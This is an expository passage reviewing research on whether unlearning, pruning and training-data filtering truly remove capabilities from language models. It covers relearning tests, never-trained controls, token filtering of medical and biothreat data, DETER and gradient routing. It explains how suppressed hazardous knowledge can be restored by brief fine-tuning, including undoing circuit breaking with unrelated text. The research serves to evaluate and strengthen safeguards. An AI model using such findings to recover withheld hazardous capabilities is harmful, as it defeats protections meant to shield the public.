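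CIR made most of the difference, and the new step, which relies on the minor components, improved on it. When Xiao and colleagues added that step to RMU without CIR, accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. They also tested whether the choice of directions mattered by removing equal numbers of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after retraining was then about 37%, the same as without the new step.

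Some results also depended on how many directions were removed. After retraining, the model scored 26.4% on the biology questions when eight directions had been removed, but 36.7% when only two had been. The higher score is worse than the result with CIR alone, so a developer who chose the number badly could weaken the protection.

These results are much better than the 88% recovery of 2024, but they don't establish that the facts are gone. According to the formula, reversing a change in a minor component takes a hundred times as many steps as reversing the same proportion of a change in the dominant one. The researchers argue that longer training would not reverse the change in practice, because the updates from different examples cancel out along minor components. They did not test whether lower precision or clever prompts recover the facts, and they warn developers not to treat the method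 as a complete guarantee.

All these tests measure knowledge of separate facts. They do not show whether a model that has lost facts about cybersecurity has also lost the skill of finding flaws in programs. Deeb and Roger's method does not transfer easily to skills (see the first section).

### Recovery of skills after pruning

Pruning permanently deletes neurons or connections, usually to make a model smaller and faster. A small adjustment therefore can't reactivate the deleted weights, as it could after suppression. If a skill returns after pruning, the model must be using parts that survived or weights that retraining added or changed.

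Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned four Qwen models specialised in mathematics or programming, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They gave each feed-forward neuron the score

S = (mean activity on the target task − mean activity on other tasks) / (standard deviation + ε)

The other tasks were answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. Again, ε is a tiny constant. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of neurons, then fine-tuned the pruned models on about 7,000 problems of the target kind. They used LoRA, which keeps the surviving weights fixed and trains small sets of new ones. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems or short programming tasks after the heaviest pruning.

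| Model | Intact | After deleting 35% of neurons | After fine-tuning | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 47% |
| Programming, 7 billion | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 43% |

About half of the lost performance returned, a much smaller share than Deeb and Roger recovered for facts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pruned models had lost a third of their feed-forward neurons and the unlearned models had lost none. Siam and colleagues also think more varied training problems could have restored more.

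Some of the damage came from pruned models often repeating symbols or phrases endlessly instead of stopping, rather than from a loss of mathematical or programming skill. The larger mathematics model did this in 99.6% of its answers after the heaviest pruning and in 18.1% after fine-tuning. The researchers accepted a correct answer even if the model then began to repeat itself, but other responses broke down before the reasoning was complete. Part of the recovery may therefore reflect less repetition rather than regained skill.

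The models that Siam and colleagues report as recovering had lost only the neurons that seemed least relevant to the task. When the most relevant neurons were deleted instead, performance came close to failure at about 5% deletion and collapsed completely at about 10%, while performance on the other tasks remained relatively stable. The study does not report whether these models could recover, which would have been the most informative test. The results therefore show that a model can partly make up for the loss of supporting neurons, but not that it can rebuild a skill after losing the neurons it relied on most.

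To test whether a pruned skill can return in new places in the network, researchers would have to fine-tune the collapsed models and then score the neurons again. If the skill returned and neurons with low scores before the pruning now had high ones, the skill would have moved. The researchers would also need to know how much of the return was new learning, since thousands of practice problems can teach mathematics to a model that never had the skill.

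## Does quick recovery show that the capability was there all along?

A model that regains a lost capability after brief training may have kept traces of it that the training reactivated, which would mean the capability was suppressed rather than removed. The model may instead have lost the capability completely and relearned it, faster than the first time because it already had related abilities.

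Deeb and Roger's test rules out new learning when a model recovers facts it could not have guessed. It doesn't rule out new learning for skills, because practicing some arithmetic problems teaches a model to solve others.

### Relearning one item can restore another

The effect is much older than language models. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski damaged a small network that had learned to link written words with meanings. Retraining it on some of the words also improved its performance on the others. In 1996, Inman Harvey and James Stone reported that even learning new, unrelated associations could briefly restore old ones.

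Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that relearning some forgotten associations can restore others in a simple type of network. They also describe an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and, after a period of forgetting, relearned some of them. Their memory for the other positions improved too, although not every study of human memory has found this effect.

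Suppose a network with weights w gives the output w · x for an input x, and the weights w₀ give the right answer for every item it has learned. If random damage adds v to these weights, the output for a learned item x₁ is wrong by v · x₁, so the squared error is (v · x₁)².

The network now relearns a different item, x₂. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by some multiple of x₂, and training stops when the output for x₂ is right. If x₂ has length 1, the remaining damage is

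v′ = v − (v · x₂)x₂

This is the operation that researchers use to remove a direction from a network's activations, applied here to the damage. If v is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared error on x₁ is proportional to the squared length of x₁. After the relearning, only the part of x₁ perpendicular to x₂ contributes to the error. If x₁ also has length 1,

expected error after / expected error before = 1 − (x₁ · x₂)²

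With x₂ = (1, 0) and x₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap x₁ · x₂ is 0.6, so the expected error falls to 64% of its previous value. The training did not include x₁ or its answer. Any overlap between the two inputs lowers the expected error, but a particular case can still get worse:

| Damage v | Squared error on x₁ before | Damage left after relearning x₂ | Squared error on x₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6.76 | (0, 1) | 0.64 |
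| (3, −2) | 0.04 | (0, −2) | 2.56 |

In the second row, the two parts of the damage had almost cancelled each other for x₁, and relearning x₂ repaired only one of them.

Stone and Jupp proved that relearning some items is more likely than not to improve performance on the others. With two weights and random items, the probability is 68%. In a network with n weights, relearning n₂ random items repairs the damage in n₂ directions, which on average removes a share n₂/n of the squared error on the other items. If a network has learned 100 items, relearning 90 of them removes an average of 90% of the squared error on the other ten when the network has 100 weights, but only 9% when it has 1,000. These results assume a linear network that has learned no more items than it has weights.

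These averages apply to random damage, so they do not carry over to unlearning, which is not random. Suppose unlearning pushed the weights equally along both inputs, so that v = x₁ + x₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Relearning x₂ would then lower the squared error on x₁ from 2.56 to 0.41, or 16% of its previous value. But if unlearning produced v = (0, 1), which changes the output for x₁ but not for x₂, relearning x₂ would restore nothing. The amount recovered therefore depends on the direction of the damage, and low recovery does not mean that little of the original learning is left.

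### Recovery and generalization

In 1998, Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre distinguished recovery from generalization. In both, training on some items improves performance on others, but recovery depends on the original learning, whereas generalization would occur without it. The improvement on x₁ in the example above is entirely recovery, because the answers for x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and training on x₂ should not help a network that had never learned x₁.

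Stone and Jupp describe the opposite case, in which both sets of items follow the same pattern and are large enough to reveal it. Even a new network trained on the first set would then do well on the second. To illustrate recovery without generalization, they imagine someone who has forgotten how to ride a unicycle and speak French. If both skills depended on the same neurons, relearning to ride could improve the person's French, even though riding lessons would not teach French to someone who never knew it.

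Retraining on a skill usually involves both effects. Researchers can separate them with a never-trained control, a comparable model that never received the training data or training signal for the capability. Let S be the training that a randomly initialized network needs to reach a fixed level, N the training that the never-trained control needs, and R the training that the model needs after losing the capability. Then

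S/R = (S/N) × (N/R)

The first factor is the speedup from general competence, and the second is the further speedup from having once had the capability. For example, if S is 100 million tokens, N is 1 million and R is 100,000, the model relearns the capability a thousand times faster than a new network learns it. General competence accounts for a factor of 100, and earlier training on the capability for only a factor of 10.

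### Withholding one skill from training

Marosi and Antal (2026) measured all three quantities in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Their main experiments used chess models that predict the next move of a game, with each move as one token. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack on the next move by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the line of attack. The player to move was in check in about 7% of the positions.

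Marosi and Antal excluded replies to check from the training loss but kept them in the text of each game, so the model received these replies as input but was never trained to predict them. They call such models "never-supervised".

They compared models at the same background loss, the average prediction error on everything except the withheld targets. This loss is the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on that material, measured in nats. Two models with the same background loss have made about the same general progress, even if one has trained for longer. Without this matching, a model might seem slow to relearn a skill only because unlearning had made it worse at everything.

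The chess models that were never trained on the skill had still learned much of it. When the player was in check, the model with 64 million weights put 44% of its probability on legal replies. It put another 48% on moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When there were at least two legal replies, the one it rated most probable matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for guessing.

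These models could have learned something from reading the replies, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks, about 9% of the total. They tested these models at the first check of new games. The legal reply the models ranked highest matched the move played in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Always choosing the most common moves would have given about 40%.

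A harder test compared the same two moves in a pair of positions, where one move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the board could never prefer the legal move in both. The smallest model trained without checks succeeded on 65% of the pairs and the largest on 78%, while fully trained models succeeded on 93% to 97%. There was only one model of each size, and the figures for models trained without checks were somewhat lower (57% to 72%) when each game could contribute only one pair.

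Much of this ability probably came from other positions in which a careless move would expose the king. Marosi and Antal use the term "corpus support" for what the rest of the training data contributes to a skill. Withholding the targets for these related positions cut the estimated corpus support by 63%, while withholding random sets of positions cut it by 33% or 19%.

They also derived a rule for models that receive only some of a skill's targets. If a model keeps a share f of them, its odds of a legal reply in a given position should be

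odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a fully trained model and odds(0) to a never-trained one with the same background loss. If these are 20 to 1 and 1 to 1, a model that keeps 10% of the targets should have odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to 1. The rule predicted the results for chess closely but was much less accurate for most of the other skills.

As the smallest of these models improved in general, the fully trained ones' odds of success at the skill grew about fivefold, while the never-trained ones' odds grew only 1.5-fold, so the never-trained models fell further behind.

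### How fast the withheld skill arrived

Marosi and Antal then restored the withheld targets and counted the tokens each model needed before it put 60% of its probability on legal replies. The table gives this count as a share of the tokens a new model of the same size needed.

| Model size | Early in training | Later | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million weights | 24.0% | 10.6% | 0.79% |
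| 24 million weights | 11.3% | 3.5% | 0.66% |
| 64 million weights | 10.9% | 0.90% | 0.25% |

For the largest of these models, 0.25% is about two training steps. Across all the chess models, the training needed at the last checkpoint was between 0.10% and 0.78%. A researcher who did not know how the models had been trained could easily have concluded that someone had taught them to answer checks and then suppressed the skill.

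These percentages need careful interpretation. The new model has to learn how the pieces move before it can learn how to answer a check, so much of its training has nothing to do with the withheld skill. The 60% level was also fairly easy to reach, because the never-trained models often started above 40% and fully trained models reached 85% to 91%.

The figures also leave out 50 preparatory steps. The saved models lacked the running averages that the training algorithm uses to scale its updates, so the researchers had to rebuild these averages and then raise the learning rate gradually. Counting these steps raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%. Because the steps contained none of the withheld targets, the original figures are better estimates of how much relevant data the models needed.

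The molecular models began recovery with almost no visible skill. They learned to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that marks a ring of atoms by placing the same digit where the ring opens and where it closes. Marosi and Antal withheld the closing digits as training targets, and a model trained this way gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the targets, the probability was 0.36, and after twelve it was 0.60.

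A score near zero therefore says little about how long a skill will take to learn. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score put pairs of models in the correct order of cost only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A measure based on general progress was right 85% of the time. To calculate it, Marosi and Antal took a model of the same size and background loss that had trained on the skill from the start, and computed

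x = log odds of the target score − log odds of that model's score

When x is zero or negative, a single line fitted to chess, molecules and web text gives

cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 + 0.97x)

Suppose the target score is 60%. If the comparison model also scores 60%, x is 0, and the never-trained model needs about 30% of the tokens that a new one needs. If the comparison model scores 80%, x is about −1, and that share falls to about 3%. For each unit that x decreased, the share fell about tenfold for chess and web text but only fourfold for molecules.

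### A false rule as a control

A competent model might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule by replacing each move the true rule called for with the move assigned to it by one fixed permutation. The two rules were equally predictable, and new models needed the same number of tokens to learn either, to within a factor of 1.06.

The never-trained models learned the true rule much faster than the false one, which took between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens. The difference grew with general progress. In the smallest model at its last checkpoint, the ratio was 12.7. The true rule took 0.79% of the tokens needed from initialization, a 127-fold reduction, so the false rule took about 10%. A factor of about 10 in that reduction would have applied to an arbitrary rule too, and the remaining factor of 12.7 was specific to chess.

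The second factor may partly reflect the difficulty of learning something false. A never-trained model already prefers many legal replies, so to learn the false rule it must give up these preferences as well as learn new ones. Either way, a specific saving does not prove that a model once had a skill, since the control models had a large saving without ever being trained on the skill.

Two further experiments show how little had to change in the network. Training only one of the upper layers, or a small set of added weights, took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole network, but still far fewer than starting from scratch. Marosi and Antal also recorded the weight changes that the returned targets produced in one 64-million-weight model. They added the same change, equal to 1.5% of the overall size of the weights, to later checkpoints from the same training run. This raised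 the probability of a legal reply to between 58% and 65% without any training. Adding the change to a model from a different training run had no effect. Switching on a skill with a small edit is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the skill and then lost it.

The newly learned skill could also be very narrow. Marosi and Antal trained a model on games without a check, then on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block because knights jump. The probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal reply fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after training on ordinary moves. Training on blocks raised it to 89%. If a model had once known both kinds of reply, retraining on one might restore the other, as in Stone and Jupp's network. This test could therefore help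 distinguish traces of an old skill from new learning.

### Facts and programming in larger models

Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment with 7-billion-weight models trained on web text, withholding the names of capital cities after mentions of their countries. When they restored the names at the last checkpoint, two models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a fully trained model had needed to reach the same level. The models did not reach that level from the three earliest checkpoints within the available training. Learning a false assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one from the last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many from initialization.

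A model cannot infer from general competence that the capital of Australia is Canberra. But the names of the capitals were still in these models' training text, and the models could have learned which country each belonged to while predicting the surrounding words. The facts were probably already in the weights, even though the models had never been trained to output them as answers. Withholding only the training signal is therefore a weaker control than withholding the data, and for facts the difference could be decisive.

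Even a small amount of leaked data can make later learning much faster. Chess models whose training data kept 3% of the replies to check later needed only a quarter as much training as models whose data kept none. Leakage also affects an experiment in which a filter reduced documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share. When the full data returned, the 7-billion-weight model regained half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Including the Rust text that slipped through the filter, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at that accuracy.

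The Rust experiment also shows that the speed of recovery depends on the test. The model had made up half of its deficit in predicting terms after 9.4 million tokens. But the share of its programs that compiled, or could be translated into runnable code, stayed between 16% and 20% for the first 126 million tokens. It reached 37% after 500 million, when the unfiltered model scored 41%. A researcher who measured only term prediction would have greatly overestimated how quickly the model learned to write programs that compile.

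### Models that once had the skill

To find out what earlier training adds, Marosi and Antal removed the ability to reply to check from fully trained chess models in four ways. They trained two groups of models further without the replies, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. They made a third group unlearn the replies by gradient ascent and a fourth by a version of RMU, which pushes the activations towards a random direction. They matched each model with one of the same size and similar background loss that had never been trained on the replies.

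Unlearned models can start relearning at a higher score than never-trained models, which would make them look faster. To correct for this, the researchers counted a never-trained model's tokens only after it had reached the unlearned model's starting score. From equal scores, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the unlearned models to reach 60%. The factor N/R in the earlier equation was therefore large, so the removal had left useful traces.

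The difference was even clearer when the researchers returned only 10% of the targets. The never-trained models reached the required level in 5 of 13 cases, and the models that had once had the skill did so in 51 of 52. Half of the 52 were already at that level when the targets returned.

Some models recovered even when further training included none of the targets. After gradient ascent, ordinary training on the rest of the chess data brought the share of probability on legal rather than unsafe replies to between 81% and 91% within 12 steps. The same training changed the share in never-trained controls by less than 3 percentage points. Since the training gave the models no practice at the skill, this difference is very strong evidence that gradient ascent had suppressed the skill rather than removed it.

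In the molecular models, never-trained networks needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as networks that had once had it. But for subject-verb agreement in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so at the low end the never-trained model learned slightly faster. Relearning speed alone would therefore have been poor evidence that a model could once choose between "is" and "are".

The grammar scores gave better evidence here. After removal, the trained models still scored between 61% and 74%, while the never-trained models scored about 50%, the level of guessing. The trained models had evidently kept some of the skill, though this barely helped them relearn the rest.

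### The relearning advantage can fade

Traces that survive the loss of a behaviour may still disappear if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial language in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. That symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and the fourth round of expansion produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The researchers trained small transformers on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six.

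The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But when these expansions appeared in the input, the models still represented them much like the other expansions of the same symbol and could use them to predict what came next. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of loss depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. A given change then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so halving the learning rate should double it. If the updates are random, they partly cancel, and the weight moves only about η√t. The same change then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², which should quadruple when the learning rate is halved.

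Tests at three learning rates matched these predictions. The expansions disappeared from the output on the first timescale, which suggests that training steadily pushed against them. The internal representations decayed on the second timescale, as expected if random noise in the updates gradually eroded them. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed at the same rate as before.

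Pulling the weights back towards their original values slowed or prevented this decay, but the models still stopped producing the missing expansions. An unlearning method that keeps the weights close to their original values may preserve traces for the same reason.

The researchers then retrained the models on the full language, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. When retraining started soon after the missing expansions disappeared from the output, the models relearned the upper three of the grammar's four levels much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning. After the longest fine-tuning, the models relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and the other three more slowly. These relearning results come from a single training run.

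Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 34 million weights that they trained on mixed English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output within 100 steps. When they switched back to mixed text at that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, it needed almost as much training to recover French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. The English-only model still learned French faster than a randomly initialized network, so general knowledge of language helped too.

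In that experiment, 1,000 steps amounted to about 33 million tokens. Marosi and Antal's chess models still had a large advantage after up to 64 million tokens of training without the replies to check. This difference may arise because the chess models continued to read the replies, while the bilingual model no longer read any French, but the studies differ in too many ways to be confident. Researchers who want to know whether fine-tuning has removed a capability therefore need to repeat the relearning test after different amounts of fine-tuning.

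### Slow relearning can mislead too

Slow relearning does not prove that a capability was removed. At every stage of fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues' models took longer to relearn the lowest level of the grammar than a new network took to learn it, even when their internal representations were intact. This level consists of simple pairs of tokens, which a new network learns within a few steps. The fine-tuned models were slower because they first had to reverse a strong tendency to avoid some of those pairs.

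At the other levels, relearning also began to slow before the representations decayed. At that stage, a simple classifier could still read the hidden symbols almost perfectly from the activations. Continued fine-tuning had made the missing expansions less and less likely, so making them likely again took more steps.

Unlearning could also shrink the gradients needed to relearn a skill. Suppose the signal for a skill, s, is intact, but the network multiplies it by two weights, g and h, to produce the output ghs. The gradient for g is proportional to h, and the gradient for h is proportional to g. If unlearning reduces both weights from 1 to 0.01, each weight's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be if the other weight were still 1. Relearning with plain gradient descent would then start very slowly, even though setting both weights back to 1 would fully restore the skill.

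A model can be made resistant to learning a capability it never had. *DETER*, for example, made medical knowledge harder to acquire by training against it during pretraining. Researchers can detect this resistance by comparing the model with an ordinary one that never had the capability. If the model needs much more training than the ordinary one, missing knowledge cannot explain the whole delay.

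Researchers can then give both models an unrelated task of similar difficulty. If the unlearned model also learns this task slowly, unlearning has made it harder to train in general. If it is slow to relearn only the lost skill, the obstruction is more specific, and the skill may still be intact. Trying other learning rates, restoring parts of the original network or measuring what the activations contain may reveal a skill that ordinary fine-tuning does not bring back.

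### A rule for reading relearning curves

The important comparison is between how much training the model that lost the capability needs to reach a target score and how much the never-trained control needs. Both models should start with the same score on the lost capability and the same background loss, and train on the same data. Researchers should choose the best learning rate for each model separately and count any preparatory steps in both training totals. The target score should be close to the original performance, and at least one test should measure the whole skill, as compiling programs did for Rust.

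| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| R is much smaller than N | Earlier training left traces that help the model relearn, so the loss was at least partly suppression. |
| R is about the same as N | The curve gives no evidence of useful traces, but traces may still exist if something else slows the training. |
| R is much larger than N | Something obstructs the training, so the curve cannot show whether the capability is gone. |

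Without N, a small R shows that the capability can be restored quickly, but not that it was there all along. R alone is enough for a developer who needs to know whether a published model is safe.

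## Can a capability be left out of training while the rest develops?

Ablation and unlearning can show that a finished model works without a capability, but the model may still have needed it during training (see the first section). Conversely, two capabilities may share so many weights in a finished network that removing one damages the other, even though each would have developed normally on its own. To find out whether training requires a capability, researchers have to train a new model from random weights, leave out the text that teaches that capability, and measure how well everything else develops.

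### Withholding medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from language models' training data while trying to preserve the models' ability in biology, the most closely related field. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages, with larger models trained on more text.

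One study compared two kinds of filter. A document filter discards every page that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter works on single tokens, so a page about greenhouse farming can lose a phrase about foodborne illness and keep the rest. The difference matters because medical content is scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents labelled medical were not medical.

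The token filter had two versions, and neither trained the model to predict medical tokens. Loss masking still let the model read those tokens, while removal replaced each one with a blank marker.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the computation spent on training the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. In other words, after 7,000 hours of training, the model without medical tokens predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model would after one hour on the same hardware. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

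The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The computation for this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights cover a factor of about 900 in computation. Since 7,000 is beyond that range, the estimate seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one.

The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made written answers to medical questions less accurate by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a figure caption. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

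Most other abilities developed normally. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on questions about other sciences or the humanities, and the models followed everyday instructions about as well as models trained on unfiltered text. When models with 521 million weights were equally bad at medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering. Some of the damage that document filtering did to biology must therefore have come from discarding useful biology text rather than from biology's dependence on medicine.

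The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier could identify medical tokens almost as well using their activations as using an unfiltered model's. But in small models trained with token filtering, the classifier was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which requires no medical knowledge.

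They then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until each predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model. They also fine-tuned a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtering model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model's initial prediction error was three times that of the token-removal model but fell steeply within a few steps.

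### Withholding hazardous biology from a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to leave out knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with the biology questions in WMDP. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% to 9% of all documents. In a weaker version, a classifier checked such documents during the last phase of training and restored about half of them. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

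The usual test would have overstated what the models knew, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they presented each answer on its own and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The filtered models scored no better than guessing. The researchers found no overall decline on tests of common sense, reading and subjects outside biology.

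The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. That is more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't large in absolute terms.

Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge. It did not improve their scores on the hazardous material, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Several unlearning experiments found that training on unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge, but such training cannot teach a model facts that the text does not contain.

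The filtered models had still learned to read technical biology. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a scientific paper at hand, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could extract them from a text and use them, so filtering offers little protection if a model can look the information up.

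A model's scores on multiple-choice questions can also rise without new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the same topics, and the scores often increased. The researchers suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### Is the knowledge absent or only hard to learn?

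*DETER* adds active suppression to document filtering. Its filter removes the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%, which makes it worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

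| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million weights | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At every model size, suppression more than doubled the number of tokens the model needed compared with document filtering alone or with RMU. At the largest size, the model needed 20 times as many tokens as with document filtering alone.

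The model trained with document filtering alone is close to a control that never trained on medical text, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole 20-fold difference. The control is imperfect because some medical text gets past the filter, and suppression may have erased what the model learned from it. But token filtering, which also removes medical passages from the remaining documents, only about doubled the requirement at the largest size. Most of the additional resistance therefore seems to come from an obstacle to learning.

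Longer fine-tuning supports this interpretation. By the end, the two largest suppressed models did about as well on medical questions as models trained with token filtering, so their extra resistance was temporary. *DETER* does not establish whether the methods differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how the network organises it.

Medicine and biology did not separate completely. In the largest model, document filtering raised the prediction error on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Suppression raised it by 4.09, 0.59 and 0.16, which is much more than filtering did for medicine but only slightly more for biology. In the smallest model, suppression raised the biology error by 1.01, so the two subjects were harder to separate there.

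The amounts of fine-tuning in the table are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study defines recovery. In *DETER*, as in Rathi and Radford's study, the researchers trained the models on educational web pages but fine-tuned and tested them on medical research articles. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style and layout of these articles as well as their content. The unfiltered model that sets the target has not had this fine-tuning, so a filtered model may reach the target while still knowing less medicine. Giving the unfiltered model the same fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger did in their tests of unlearning, would make the comparison fairer.

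### Confining a capability to chosen parts

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A strict classifier also discards a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was strict enough to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

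An alternative is to let the model learn the capability but control which weights store it, then delete those weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how the network learns from each example. In ordinary training, the network first makes a prediction. The training algorithm then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. Gradient routing leaves the prediction unchanged but blocks part of the backward calculation:

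h = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here a is an activation, and stop(a) has the same value but passes no learning signal backwards. The result h therefore always equals a. Learning proceeds normally if m is 1, but if m is 0, the example's learning signal cannot pass back through a to the weights that produce it. For text about the unwanted subject, the researchers set m to 1 for a few designated neurons and to 0 for the other neurons in the same layers.

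"Gradient Routing" first tested its method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The method routed stories that mentioned forests or trees to extra neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing removed more of the ability to predict such stories than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering better resisted retraining on 64 forest stories. After correcting for general damage, routing was only about as resistant as RMU. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

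In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the immediate damage was not selective. It became selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and then retrained it on two virology documents. The remaining increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were excluded from the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

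Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". They suggest that the routed examples create useful features in the designated neurons, which then also help to predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they are less likely to learn the same features. A comparison with another design supports this account. When the researchers gave labelled and unlabelled stories separate feed-forward blocks, the designated block took no part in processing the unlabelled stories. Deleting it removed the capability only when every forest story had a label.

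Shilov and colleagues improved the method by blocking changes to the weights directly, so that text about the unwanted subject can change only the designated weights. They set the designated weights to zero while training on some of the text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network normally.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. After deleting these parts, they measured how much biology text the model had to train on to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They compared it with a model that had unlearned biology through RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter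 also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Routing and deletion | 92 million |

The model with the deleted parts was about as slow to relearn biology as one that had never trained on biology articles. It also predicted text on medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model, though it was worse at biology than either filtered model. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics.

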